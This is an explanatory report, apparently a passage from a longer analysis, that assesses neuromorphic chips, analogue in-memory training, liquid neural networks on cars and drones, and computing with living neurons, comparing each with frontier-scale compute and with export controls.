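Another round of learning from a stronger Qwen model raised the AIME score to 46.7. Pan and colleagues attribute the gaps mainly to the amount and quality of data in the later stages of training. Spikes probably didn't cause them, since the scores in the table are for the version without spikes, and the spiking version lost only 0.69 per cent on a separate set of eight tests. The results suggest a low-compute conversion preserves general knowledge much better than difficult reasoning, and difficult reasoning matters more at the frontier.

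The power saving of 46 to 48 per cent comes from simulation. The team simulated a circuit that multiplies matrices using spikes, designed for a 28-nanometre process, and compared it with a simulated circuit that uses 8-bit whole numbers. The spiking circuit drew 161 milliwatts instead of 310 at a clock speed of 250 megahertz, and 317 instead of 593 at 500 megahertz. It also took up 70.6 per cent less area. The simulation covered only one part of a chip and left out the external memory that a complete system would need.

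Lower power doesn't necessarily mean less energy for the same work. The spiking circuit takes in each value one binary digit at a time, over seven steps. If it needed seven clock cycles for a job that the ordinary circuit finished in one, it would use more than three times as much energy, despite drawing half the power. Because it is smaller, more than three copies would fit in the same space, but using them would shorten the job without reducing its energy use. A fair test would compare the joules each circuit uses per multiplication at the same output.

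### Training on the new hardware itself

Researchers have trained some very small networks on neuromorphic chips. Nesbit, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *All On-Board*, ran both the learning algorithm and a simulated task on Loihi 2. In the task, CartPole, an agent has to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart. The chip trained as many successful agents as a conventional processor did, in half the time and with about a hundredth of the dynamic power, which excludes what a chip draws when idle. Haag, Metzner and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-signal implementation of feedback-control optimizer for single-layer Spiking Neural Networks*, trained a one-layer network on two simple classification problems and matched the accuracy of standard training. Training on the chip could be useful for a robot that has to adapt on the spot, but CartPole is a beginner's exercise in machine learning.

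Other proposals are still designs. *NeuronFabric* (2026) describes a chip, so far existing only in software, whose neurons would each store and update their own weights. *An all-transistor physical-learning transformer can be trained to perform in-context learning* (2026) simulates a circuit that could physically train itself as a transformer, but the circuit has only 444 parameters and the paper calls the design "an idealised sketch".

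The most ambitious work uses analogue in-memory computing. A grid of memory cells stores each weight as an electrical conductance. When the chip applies the inputs as voltages, each cell passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance, and the currents add up along the wires to give the weighted sums directly. The same grid can do the backward pass if the chip applies the errors from the other side.

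Updating the weights is much harder. The chip changes a cell's conductance with electrical pulses, which have a minimum size and often work better in one direction than the other. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta note that training is more sensitive than inference to the resulting errors and to cells that drift over time, and they call broad use of this kind of training an open problem.

In *Making Analog Training Scale*, Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on Shakespeare's text. Storing its weights or its layers' outputs in eight bits did almost no harm, but storing the gradients in eight bits ruined the training. Gradients need more precision because each is the sum of many contributions that largely cancel out. If two contributions are +10.0 and −9.9, their sum is 0.1, but rounding both to whole numbers makes it 0.

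One solution is to do the forward and backward multiplications on the analogue grid and compute the gradients in digital circuits. Digital memory also keeps a running total of weight changes that are too small to write to the grid. If the smallest pulse changes a weight by 0.001 and each training step requires a change of 0.0004, the total reaches 0.0012 after three steps. The chip then sends one pulse and carries over the remaining 0.0002.

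Wu and colleagues used this method to train transformers with 6.8 million to 123.6 million parameters, the largest on 2.4 billion tokens of web text. The loss fell with model size almost as fast as it does in digital training. According to their fitted trends, a model ten times larger, trained on proportionately more data, has a loss 41 per cent lower on analogue hardware and 42 per cent lower on digital hardware. But the analogue loss was higher at every size, and the team ran each size only once.

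All of this work was simulated, using measurements of real memory cells. Nobody appears to have trained a language model on a physical neuromorphic or analogue in-memory chip. Of the networks in Wu and colleagues' survey whose layers were all analogue, the largest trained with physical hardware was a 2018 network with about 205,000 weights that classified small photographs.

The table compares these efforts with a frontier training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimates use the formula from the first section, six operations per parameter per token, with two exceptions. The figure for the photograph classifier is based on an assumed 100 passes through 50,000 images. The figure for SpikingBrain 2 was calculated assuming that its A100s ran at full speed throughout, so the model's real total must be lower.

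| Training run | Hardware | Parameters in use | Approximate FLOP | How many times larger 10²⁶ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph classifier, 2018 | Physical analogue memory | 205,000 | 6 × 10¹² | 16 trillion |
| Wu and colleagues' largest transformer | Simulated analogue memory | 123.5 million | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 56 million |
| SpikingBrain 2, language model conversion | Nvidia GPUs | 5 billion | Under 5.2 × 10²¹ | More than 19,000 |
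| SpikingBrain 1, larger model's conversion | MetaX GPUs | 12 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 8,700 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the model SpikingBrain 1 started from | Conventional | 7 billion | 7.6 × 10²³ | 130 |

An H100 could do the arithmetic for Wu and colleagues' largest transformer in about 75 minutes. This small scale is one obstacle. Another is that their design still needs digital circuits for the gradients, and converters between digital numbers and analogue currents. They simulated precise converters, which can use a lot of energy and space in a real chip. They did not model this energy use or space, so they do not claim that the method would use less energy than a GPU.

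## Liquid neural networks and AI on drones

A liquid neural network is a kind of model that runs on any processor that does ordinary arithmetic, from a GPU to the chip in a phone, whereas spiking networks need special chips to show their advantages. Liquid networks therefore bear on Premise 1, that frontier AI needs very large compute. If very small networks could do the work of large ones, a country would need fewer advanced chips. Researchers have tested this idea mainly on cars and drones.

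### A neuron whose speed changes

Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, introduced the idea with an equation for how each unit changes over time:

dx/dt = −[1/τ + f] × x + f × A

Here x is the unit's state, a number that it carries over time, and dx/dt is how fast that number is changing. The time constant τ sets how slowly the state leaks back to zero when there is no input. A small neural network computes f from the current input and the states of the units, and A is the value towards which f pulls the state. The equation can also be written as dx/dt = −x/τ + f × (A − x), where the first term is the leak and the second is the pull towards A.

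Because f also appears in the first bracket, a strong input makes the unit respond faster as well as pulling it towards A. The unit's effective time constant is τ / (1 + τf). If τ is 1 second and A is 1, the state decays with a time constant of 1 second when f is 0. If an input raises f to 4, the time constant drops to 0.2 seconds and the state rises quickly towards 0.8. When the input stops, the state fades at the slower rate again. The word "liquid" refers to this changing time constant, which in earlier networks of this type stayed fixed after training.

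Hasani and colleagues based the equation loosely on small animals' nerve cells, many of which do not spike. They also proved that a unit's state always stays within the range set by zero and its A values, however large the input, which is useful in a network that steers a machine.

### Removing the solver

A computer has to approximate this equation in small time steps, using a program called a numerical solver. One step of the solver that Hasani and colleagues designed is

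new x = (x + Δt × f × A) / (1 + Δt × [1/τ + f])

where Δt is the length of the step. Take the unit above, starting at zero with f at 4. After 0.1 seconds its true state is 0.315. A single step of 0.1 seconds gives 0.267, and four steps of 0.025 seconds give 0.301. More steps give a better answer but cost more arithmetic, and training has to store every step and work back through it.

If f never changed, a simple formula would give the exact answer. It does change, because the input does. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-form continuous-time neural networks*, found a close approximation that needs no solver, and built a new network from it, known as a CfC:

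x(t) = σ(−f × t) × g + [1 − σ(−f × t)] × h

Three small networks, which share their first layers, compute f, g and h. The time since the last input is t, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. When f is 1, the state is 27 per cent g and 73 per cent h after one second, and 5 per cent g and 95 per cent h after three seconds. The computer calculates the state once per input, however long the gap, which suits sensors that report at irregular times. *MTLiquid* (2026) uses CfCs in lightweight health monitors partly for this reason.

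The CfC already differs considerably from the original equation. The approximation applied to a neuron with one input and no connection back to itself. Hasani and colleagues then replaced its exponential decay with the sigmoid σ, because the decay made gradients vanish in training. They also replaced fixed parameters such as A with small networks. The resulting state moves between two values at a speed that depends on the input.

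The new form was much faster. In a test of recognising people's activities from smartphone sensors, one version took 0.097 minutes per pass through the training data and was 87.0 per cent accurate. The most accurate solver-based model took 8.49 minutes and was 84.6 per cent accurate. In predicting the movements of a simulated walking robot, a CfC had a lower error than a transformer and trained ten times as fast.

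These are small problems. For language modelling, where data and computing resources are plentiful, Hasani and colleagues call transformers "great choices". They recommend CfCs when data are scarce or irregular, when the model has to run with little computing power, or when people need to understand its decisions.

### Steering a car

The best-known liquid network steers a car with 19 neurons. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues described it in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (2020). They connected the neurons to 32 features of the camera image through 253 synapses, in a layout modelled on the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*.

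The figure of 19 leaves out most of the system. A conventional image-processing network first extracts the 32 features, and the two parts have a total of 75,000 trainable parameters, according to MIT CSAIL's *New deep learning models require fewer neurons*. The researchers trained both parts together on many hours of video of people driving around Boston, then tested them on a real car.

The researchers compared the system with a larger convolutional network, a standard type for images, and with two versions that replaced the 19 neurons with another recurrent network. One version used an LSTM, a widely used design from the 1990s, and the other used a continuous-time network with fixed time constants. Yuan (2020) reports similar errors for all of them, although the liquid system was 63 times smaller than the convolutional network, which implies that the convolutional network had about 4.7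 million parameters. The liquid system also performed much better when the researchers added noise to the camera images.

The task was only to keep the car in its lane. The network turned images into a steering angle and did not have to plan a route or handle junctions.

### Flying to a red chair

In *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023) gave neural networks the harder task of flying a drone to a target in unfamiliar places. A human pilot first flew the drone towards several objects in a wood. The researchers then trained each network to copy the pilot's commands using only the camera images.

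In the main test, the drone started about 10 metres from a red camping chair. It had to come within 2 metres of the chair and keep it in the centre of the picture for 10 seconds. Each network made 40 attempts in each of four places. The last was a brick patio with other chairs, some also red. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Network | Training wood | Another part of the wood | Lawn on a campus | Brick patio |
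|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid, closed-form (CfC) | 85 | 95 | 90 | 67.5 |
| Liquid, with a solver | 100 | 95 | 57.5 | 52.5 |
| LSTM | 82.5 | 92.5 | 62.5 | 27.5 |
| ODE-RNN (recurrent, with a solver) | 62.5 | 82.5 | 17.5 | 25 |
| GRU-ODE (recurrent, with a solver) | 50 | 17.5 | 32.5 | 17.5 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the woods, the LSTM did nearly as well as the CfC. The gap was wider in unfamiliar places. On the patio, the CfC reached the chair 27 times out of 40 and the LSTM 11 times. The older kind of liquid network did slightly worse than the LSTM on the lawn, so the advantage belongs mostly to the CfC. In a separate test from 20 metres, twice the training distance, the CfC succeeded 9 times out of 10 and the LSTM never did. From 30 metres, the CfC succeeded twice.

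Chahine and colleagues believe that liquid networks capture the cause and effect behind a task. They cite maps of which parts of the image most affected each network, where the chair was the main influence on the liquid ones. The flights are good evidence that the CfC was more robust, but weaker evidence for the cause-and-effect explanation. The researchers flew one tuned network of each type, so some of the differences in performance may come from luck in training.

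All the rival networks were small. Chahine and colleagues acknowledge that very large models also generalise well, but excluded them because a drone cannot carry enough computing power to run them. The experiment shows which small network is best for a drone, but not how it would compare with a large one. Quach, Chahine and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, later trained liquid networks in a simulator and moved them to a real drone.

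### What Liquid AI kept

Hasani, Lechner and two of their colleagues from MIT founded Liquid AI, a company that makes language models for phones and laptops. Its *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes models with 350 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and one with 8.3 billion that uses 1.5 billion for each token. Anyone can download the models.

The company chose their design by automated search. It trained candidate designs, timed them on a Samsung phone and a laptop with an AMD processor, and discarded any that were too slow or needed too much memory. The candidates included CfCs and another liquid design called Liquid-S4. The search repeatedly settled on something simpler. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model, 6 of the 16 layers use attention, the transformer's comparison of each token with earlier ones. The other 10 are gated short convolutions, which work as follows:

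y[t] = B[t] × v[t]

z[t] = k₀y[t] + k₁y[t−1] + k₂y[t−2]

output[t] = C[t] × z[t]

The layer computes v, B and C from the current token, then mixes the result with those of the two previous tokens using trained weights k₀, k₁ and k₂. It has no differential equation, no time constant and no state that decays over time. It resembles the original liquid unit only in that the input controls how much of a signal gets through, which is also true of an LSTM. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), a survey, credits the LFM2 family with scaling "liquid-inspired architectures" to billions of parameters, but these models keep very little of the original mathematics.

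That does not prove that liquid equations would fail in a large model. The search was for small models that run fast on existing phones with existing software, so it favoured designs that already suit those chips, which is consistent with Hooker's hardware lottery.

LFM2 models are fast for their quality. The table compares some of them with rivals on a Samsung Galaxy S25, each writing a reply to a 1,000-token prompt. The last three columns are percentage scores from tests Liquid AI ran itself, covering general knowledge (MMLU), following instructions (IFEval) and mathematics (MATH 500).

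| Model | Parameters | Tokens per second | MMLU | IFEval | MATH 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-1.2B | 1.2 billion | 69.8 | 55.2 | 74.9 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-3-1B (Google) | 1 billion | 67.5 | 40.1 | 62.9 | 43.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (Meta) | 1.2 billion | 54.6 | 46.6 | 52.4 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (Alibaba) | 1.7 billion | 39.7 | 59.1 | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| LFM2-2.6B | 2.6 billion | 33.8 | 64.4 | 79.6 | 63.6 |
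| Qwen3-4B (Alibaba) | 4 billion | 17.2 | 72.3 | 85.6 | 85.6 |

The larger LFM2 model generates text twice as fast as Qwen3-4B but scores well below it in mathematics. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, LFM2-2.6B scored 26.6 per cent, slightly above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

Liquid AI also trained these models conventionally. It trained each of the smaller ones on about 11 trillion tokens, partly to imitate an earlier Liquid AI model with 7 billion parameters. For LFM2-2.6B, that took roughly 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, about a six-hundredth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. For later training on example conversations, the company used eight H100s per run.

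Published runs of a liquid network on a neuromorphic chip are hard to find, but Abreu and colleagues ran a language model with a similar recurrent unit on Loihi 2. Like the CfC, that unit blends old and new information in proportions set by the input, but it doesn't use elapsed time. Liquid units pass continuous values instead of spikes, so they would not get the full benefit of a chip designed to compute only when signals arrive.

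### A drone that sees and steers with spikes

Researchers have flown a drone using a spiking neural network on neuromorphic hardware. In *Fully neuromorphic vision and control for autonomous drone flight* (2023), Paredes-Vallés, Hagenaars and colleagues at Delft University of Technology fitted a one-kilogram drone with a downward-facing event camera and two of Intel's first-generation Loihi chips in a package the size of a USB stick. The camera produces sparse signals, which suit neuromorphic chips.

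The network has 28,800 neurons, divided into four identical copies that each process one corner of the image. Each copy estimates how the ground is moving across its corner. If the ground moves left in all four corners, the drone is drifting right, and if it spreads outwards in all four, the drone is descending. A final layer turns these estimates into commands for thrust and tilt. The researchers trained the vision part on 25 minutes of recorded flight and evolved the final layer in a simulator, keeping the best controllers from each generation and mutating them at random.

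On board, the system produced about 200 commands a second, and the drone could hover, land and fly sideways. In a separate comparison on recorded data, Loihi used 7 to 27 microjoules each time it ran the vision network, depending on how much was moving. Nvidia's Jetson Nano, an edge computer from 2019, used 75,000 to 86,000 microjoules and ran the network 14 to 26 times a second, far too slowly for this drone.

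Those figures count only the power above what each device draws when idle. Counting total power reduces Loihi's advantage from several thousand times to between about 35 and 275 times. That is a little unfair to Loihi, because the test board carried 32 chips and the drone needs two. The comparison is also unfair to the Jetson, which had to simulate spikes in software not written for the purpose. Paredes-Vallés and colleagues note that a conventional network would run more efficiently on the Jetson. The version on Loihi also had an error 50 per cent higher than the best conventional network they tested.

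The network also assumed a flat, motionless floor, and the drone could not land in near darkness. The evolved controller could not reach the higher sideways speeds, so the team used a hand-tuned one for the more demanding flights. An ordinary computer still had to pass the camera's signals to Loihi, and the speed of that connection limited the design.

The energy saving matters more on smaller drones. A one-kilogram quadcopter needs perhaps 100 to 200 watts to stay in the air, so replacing a 2-watt computer adds little to its flight time. A 30-gram drone might hover on less than 10 watts, so a 2-watt computer would substantially shorten its flight time, even before counting the computer's weight. Paredes-Vallés and colleagues name drones under 30 grams as the goal.

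### Military interest

The US Air Force Research Laboratory, the Air Force's AI Accelerator and Boeing were among the sponsors of the MIT drone study, according to GPS Daily's *Drones navigate unseen environments with liquid neural networks*. MIT EECS's article of the same title suggests civilian uses such as search and rescue, delivery and wildlife monitoring.

Funding shows interest, but none of these studies describes a weapon or a military trial. The skill that Chahine and colleagues tested does have an obvious military use, because a drone that can recognise a target and fly to it using only its own camera does not need a radio link that an enemy could jam. Finding a camouflaged vehicle from the air is much harder than flying to a chair 10 metres away, and the MIT results do not show how well the networks would do it.

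### Why the controls hardly touch these systems

The MIT researchers flew a drone made by the Chinese company DJI, with a DJI add-on computer that contained an Nvidia Jetson TX2. On the TPP scale used in US export controls, a Jetson TX2 scores about 20, compared with nearly 16,000 for an H100. The controls target chips that can train and serve large models, and a network with 75,000 parameters doesn't need one. LFM2's larger models run on a phone's main processor, and phone makers ship more than a billion phones a year.

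Training is only slightly more exposed to the controls. A Chinese company can still rent the equivalent of about 760 H100s abroad without its supplier needing a licence. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, that many chips could do the calculations to train LFM2-2.6B in less than a week. This is the access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe, and at this scale the controls hardly delay it.

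Advanced chips can still matter indirectly. A country with better large models can make better small ones through distillation, which Liquid AI used. Large models can also write code for a drone or label the video used to train its network. For those purposes, though, a downloadable model from someone else may be good enough.

### Why a good drone pilot says little about frontier models

Their small size also makes these systems poor evidence against Premise 1. The lane-keeping system's 75,000 parameters take up 75 kilobytes at one byte each, about as much as 12,000 words of plain English text. That is enough to link the edge of a road to a steering angle. A frontier model needs far more, because it stores most of its knowledge of law, chemistry, programming and many other subjects in its parameters. A better equation for each neuron does not remove the need to store that knowledge or to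 learn it from trillions of tokens.

When Liquid AI moved from steering to language, its models grew from thousands of parameters to billions, and it trained them on trillions of tokens, as its competitors do. The models run well on phones, but they still improve with size. The 2.6-billion-parameter model scored 9 points higher than the 1.2-billion-parameter one on MMLU and 21 points higher in mathematics.

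## Computing with living neurons

Spiking and liquid networks imitate nerve cells, whereas biological computing uses the cells themselves. Its supporters hope it will offer the brain's low energy use and ability to learn from little experience. Some call the idea "organoid intelligence", a term that Thomas Hartung's team coined, according to the review *Opportunities and Challenges of Brain-on-a-Chip Interfaces*. So far, researchers have tried it only on tasks that an ordinary computer does easily.

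### Connecting neurons to a computer

Researchers usually start with stem cells, which can develop into other kinds of cell and which laboratories can make from a donor's skin or blood. In the best-known experiment, reported in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022), Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues grew human neurons from stem cells in two ways. Treating the cells with signalling chemicals produced neurons that were ready to test after about 80 days, while switching on a single gene produced active neurons in 14 to 24 days. They also used brain cells from mouse embryos, which were ready in about 10 days.

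The neurons go onto a multielectrode array, a chip with a grid of tiny electrodes on its surface. In a flat culture, they spread out in a single layer and connect to one another. In an organoid, they grow into a small ball, which allows more complicated connections. But the electrodes lie flat underneath, so they reach only the neurons on the organoid's surface (*Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms*, a review).

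A computer then works with the cells in a loop:

1. Software turns information into electrical pulses. The choice of electrode might stand for an object's position, and the pulse rate for its distance.
2. The pulses make nearby neurons fire, and the activity spreads through their connections.
3. The electrodes record the firing, and software counts the spikes.
4. Software turns the counts into an output, such as a movement.
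5. Software sends more pulses that depend on the result, and the neurons may change their connections in response.

The living cells do only the second step and the changes in the fifth. Ordinary chips do the rest.

### Playing Pong

Kagan's team, based at the Melbourne start-up Cortical Labs, called its system DishBrain and connected it to a simple version of the arcade game Pong, in which a paddle has to intercept a ball. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position with 4 to 40 pulses a second. Activity in one part of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down. After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same brief burst of pulses. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of random pulses, and the ball set off again in a random direction.

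The feedback was based on a theory called the free energy principle, which holds that living systems act to make their sensations more predictable. The theory measures the surprise of an event as −ln p, where p is the probability the system gave the event. A language model's pretraining loss uses the same formula. An event with probability 0.9 has a surprise of 0.11, and one with probability 0.1 has a surprise of 2.3. A culture that hits the ball receives less surprising feedback, so the theory predicts that its connections will shift towards playing better.

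Kagan and colleagues compared the average number of hits before a miss in the first 5 minutes of each 20-minute session with the average in the last 15.

| Group | Sessions | What moved the paddle | Did rallies get longer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | 138, from 11 cultures | Neurons, with feedback | Yes |
| Mouse neurons | 101, from 9 cultures | Neurons, with feedback | Yes |
| Neurons told nothing about the ball | 42, from 20 cultures | Spontaneous firing | No |
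| Growth medium without cells | 80, from 6 arrays | Electrical noise | No |
| Simulation | 38, from 3 random seeds | Random numbers | No |

In the last 15 minutes, both kinds of neuron had longer rallies than every control group. The human cultures started worse than the simulation and the dishes without cells, so part of their improvement was catching up. Other measures were less clear. For instance, human cultures did not have significantly more rallies of over three hits than dishes without cells.

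A further experiment, with 486 sessions over three days, is better evidence of learning. All the cultures received information about the ball, but only those that also received the full feedback improved significantly over a session. Cultures for which the ball bounced on after a miss did not improve. Kidney cells, which do not fire, showed no learning either.

The reported significance tests seem to count every session separately, although the 138 human sessions came from only 11 cultures, so the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The theory is less well supported than the result. Kagan and colleagues note that regular pulses may simply stabilise connections and random ones disrupt them, and they call their support for the theory "not conclusive". The idea that cultured neurons can learn is older than DishBrain. According to *Emerging brain organoids*, Shahaf and Marom reported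 such learning in rat neurons more than 20 years ago.

Kagan and colleagues found no robust improvement in the cultures' play from one day to the next, and the neurons appeared to learn the game again in each session. The researchers consider this unsurprising, since cortical neurons are not specialised for long-term memory.

### The dispute over "sentience"

Kagan and colleagues wrote that the cultures showed "intelligent and sentient behavior". They defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Thirty scientists objected in a letter, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), which defended the scientific community's widespread negative reaction. In a 2022 blog post, The NESS, a sceptics' society, argued that even Pong was only a metaphor, since a computer could have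 displayed the same signals as any of hundreds of other things.

Kagan, Razi and colleagues replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023) that they had meant the word to be "deflationary", a technical term like the theory's "surprise". They proposed that future papers include glossaries. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones told the Science Media Centre that the cultures showed simple circuit responses, which were scientifically important but "not SciFi style intelligence in a dish".

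The definition is broad enough that it might also cover the small network that learned to balance a pole on Loihi 2. The word is therefore a poor guide to what a culture can compute, and dropping it would not change the Pong results.

### Recognising voices with an organoid

In 2023 Hongwei Cai, Feng Guo and colleagues at Indiana University Bloomington built Brainoware, a system in which one brain organoid sits on an array of thousands of electrodes. They converted 240 recordings of eight people speaking into patterns of pulses, and a machine-learning program used the organoid's responses to identify the speaker. The program was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Lena Smirnova of Johns Hopkins University notes in Slashdot's *Human Brain Cells Hooked Up To a Chip Can Do Speech Recognition* that the organoid was reacting to electrical pulses, not hearing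 speech.

Brainoware uses reservoir computing. The organoid is the reservoir, a complicated network that transforms the input, and a decoder on an ordinary computer learns to interpret its output. To identify speakers, the decoder used logistic regression, according to *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing*. It gives each speaker a score, a weighted sum of the organoid's firing rates, and picks the speaker with the highest score. It learns the weights from labelled recordings.

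A reservoir can let such a simple decoder do a task it could not do alone. Suppose the decoder has to report whether exactly one of two electrodes delivered a pulse. Let a be 1 if the first electrode did and 0 otherwise, and define b the same way for the second. No weighted sum of a and b, compared with a threshold, is right in all four cases. But if some neurons fire only when both pulses arrive, they supply the product ab, and a + b − 2ab gives the correct answer every time. An organoid whose neurons respond in many different ways could supply many such combinations.

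The 78 per cent score does not show how much the organoid contributed. Giving the same decoder the pulses directly, without the organoid, would help test this. The best clue is that accuracy rose from about 51 per cent to 78 during training, which took two days according to Freethink's *Cyborg computer combining AI and human brain cells really works*. The organoid could account for some of that rise if its connections changed. But an untrained organoid with a decoder was already far better than guessing, and the decoder may have been responsible for much of that initial accuracy.

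The team also used Brainoware to predict the values of a chaotic equation, which look random although each follows exactly from the earlier ones. With a linear decoder, it achieved a regression score of 0.82, where 1 would be perfect. Conventional neural networks were more accurate than Brainoware on speech.

DishBrain's decoder was much simpler than the one used for voice recognition, and mainly compared the activity of two regions. Its Pong result is therefore clearer evidence that the neurons learned something, even though recognising voices sounds more impressive.

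### Neurons for rent and for sale

The Swiss company FinalSpark lets researchers experiment on organoids over the internet. *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing* (Jordan, Kutter and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that stimulates and records the organoids around the clock. Each organoid is about half a millimetre across and sits on eight electrodes. Access costs $1,000 a month, according to National Geographic's *Scientists want to build 'living' computers*, and users can also expose the neurons to dopamine and serotonin as part of training. One team has used the platform to study Braille recognition, in *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*.

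Cortical Labs sells a machine called the CL1 for about $35,000. It contains a flat culture of human neurons on a chip, along with pumps, temperature control and software. Most accounts say it has 200,000 neurons, but IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) reports 16 million in a set of 20 machines, or 800,000 each.

Early in 2026 the company showed a CL1 playing the shooting game Doom. The neurons receive pulses that represent the game, and their firing controls a player in it. They do not run the game's software, although headlines such as TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026) could give that impression. Antena 3's *Un startup construiește primul „centru biologic de date” din lume* ("A start-up is building the world's first 'biological data centre'") describes the game as a simplified version and the set-up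 as very restricted. Software between the game and the cells can also learn, so a demonstration like this cannot show how much the neurons contributed unless it has controls like those for Pong.

The company then moved into data centres. It planned 120 CL1s in Melbourne, and in August 2026 it showed a rack of 20 in Singapore with the operator DayOne and the National University of Singapore's medical school. DayOne says the Singapore project could grow to 1,000 machines if the technology is proven and regulators approve. The partners plan to start by measuring performance and efficiency, so they have yet to establish what the machines are useful for.

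Hon Weng Chong, chief executive of Cortical Labs, said in the announcement from NUS Medicine (2026) that biological computing "supplements AI in areas where data is sparse". He named drug discovery, humanoid robots, cybersecurity and fraud detection. The company does not present the CL1 as a replacement for GPUs, and its position is close to the middle view that new hardware finds a niche without displacing advanced chips.

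In 2024, Tianjin University and the Southern University of Science and Technology in China announced MetaBOC, an open-source system for connecting an organoid to a robot. They said it had learned to avoid obstacles, track targets and grasp objects. As with Doom, this claim is hard to judge without a test in which the same software steers the robot with no organoid attached. Widely shared pictures of a robot with pink tissue in its head were illustrations of possible future uses.

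### The energy of keeping cells alive

The company puts each CL1 at about 25 watts, according to Stan (2026), in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*. A brain runs its 86 billion neurons on about 20 watts, so the CL1's 200,000 neurons would use about 47 microwatts (millionths of a watt). The machine therefore uses roughly 500,000 times as much power as its neurons, to keep them warm and fed, to stimulate and record them, and to run its software. Chong's statement that the CL1 uses less energy than a handheld calculator, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Human brain cells set to power two new data centers*, can be true only of the cells.

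Matching the number of neurons in one human brain would take 430,000 CL1s, which would cost $15 billion and draw almost 11 megawatts. With 800,000 neurons in each machine, it would take about 107,500 machines and 2.7 megawatts. Larger cultures could share the same pumps and heaters, so these figures should fall as the technology improves. They still show that using brain cells isn't enough to match the brain's efficiency, which depends partly on the body's life support.

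Cortical Labs says a full rack uses 800 to 1,000 watts, which Stan compares with more than 100 kilowatts for some AI racks. The comparison means little unless we know how much work each rack does. The partners' announcement of the Singapore rack included no energy figures.

### Lifespan, variation and copying

CL1 neurons live for up to six months, and FinalSpark's organoids can last a little over 100 days. The example training run in the first section would take three and a half months on ten thousand H100s, about as long as the organoids can last. Replacing dead cultures requires a steady flow of laboratory materials, which suppliers might be able to cut off.

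No two cultures are alike, because the cells settle and connect at random. In the Pong experiment, a culture did no better than the controls when activity was too uneven between the two regions that moved the paddle. A chip factory would reject chips that varied this much, but a company selling neurons would have to test each culture and perhaps adapt the software to it.

The biggest obstacle to large-scale use is probably that nobody can copy a trained culture. The neurons store what they learn in their physical connections, and electrodes cannot read the strength of every connection or reproduce those strengths in another culture. Jordan and colleagues say that biological networks need "entirely new methods", because researchers cannot update them the way they update the weights of an artificial network. An operator with 1,000 CL1s would have to train 1,000 cultures separately, then train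 their replacements when they died.

Getting information into a culture is also slow. DishBrain had eight input electrodes, each delivering at most 40 pulses a second. Even if every possible pulse carried one bit, the culture would receive 320 bits a second. A language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens needs 17 bits to identify each one, so the 15 trillion tokens in the example training run come to about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. Delivering them once through DishBrain's electrodes would take about 25,000 years. Better codes and more electrodes would shorten the time, but a recent data-centre chip reads 5,000 gigabytes from its memory every second.

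Feedback is just as limited. DishBrain's cultures received one signal for each hit or miss, and all their connections had to learn from it, whereas ordinary training corrects each parameter separately. Each miss also took four seconds, so a 20-minute session could include at most 300.

### A frontier training run in a dish

The brain's estimated 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second give a rough idea of a culture's computing power. DishBrain's mouse cultures began with about 800,000 cells. If all of them were neurons, and as active and well connected as the average neuron in a brain, their share would be

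800,000 / 86 billion ≈ 9.3 × 10⁻⁶

Multiplying the brain's rate by this share gives between 6.5 × 10⁸ and 6.5 × 10⁹ operations per second. If each counts as one FLOP, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take

10²⁶ / (6.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 0.5 billion years

at the higher rate, and about 5 billion years at the lower one. The Earth is 4.5 billion years old. The Singapore rack, with IO+'s figure of 16 million neurons, would need 24 million to 240 million years.

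An H100 does between 150,000 and 1.5 million times as many operations per second as the culture. It draws 28 times as much power as a CL1, so even if the CL1 holds 800,000 neurons, the H100 does at least 5,000 times as much arithmetic per joule.

The estimate could be wrong by a large factor. Cortical neurons have several times as many connections as the average neuron in the brain, which would make the culture compute faster, but neurons in a dish may form fewer connections. A synapse also does more than add or multiply. Even if each synaptic operation counted as 1,000 FLOP, the run would take at least 500,000 years.

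The calculation does not rule out neurons learning what a frontier model learns. By the same reasoning, a whole human brain would need 4,500 to 45,000 years to complete the training run, yet people learn to speak, read and do skilled work in about 25 years, and from far less text. If a large culture of neurons could learn as efficiently as a person does, a FLOP count would badly underestimate its ability to learn.

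Efficient learning is the strongest part of the case for biological computing. Cortical Labs says its systems need "minimal energy and training data to master complex tasks". DishBrain's cultures improved within about five minutes. In that time they would have performed at most 2 × 10¹² synaptic operations, equivalent to two milliseconds' work for an H100. But Pong is a very easy task, and a one-line program that moves the paddle towards the ball would play it better with no training. The neurons in a dish also connect largely at random, without the structure that a newborn brain inherits.

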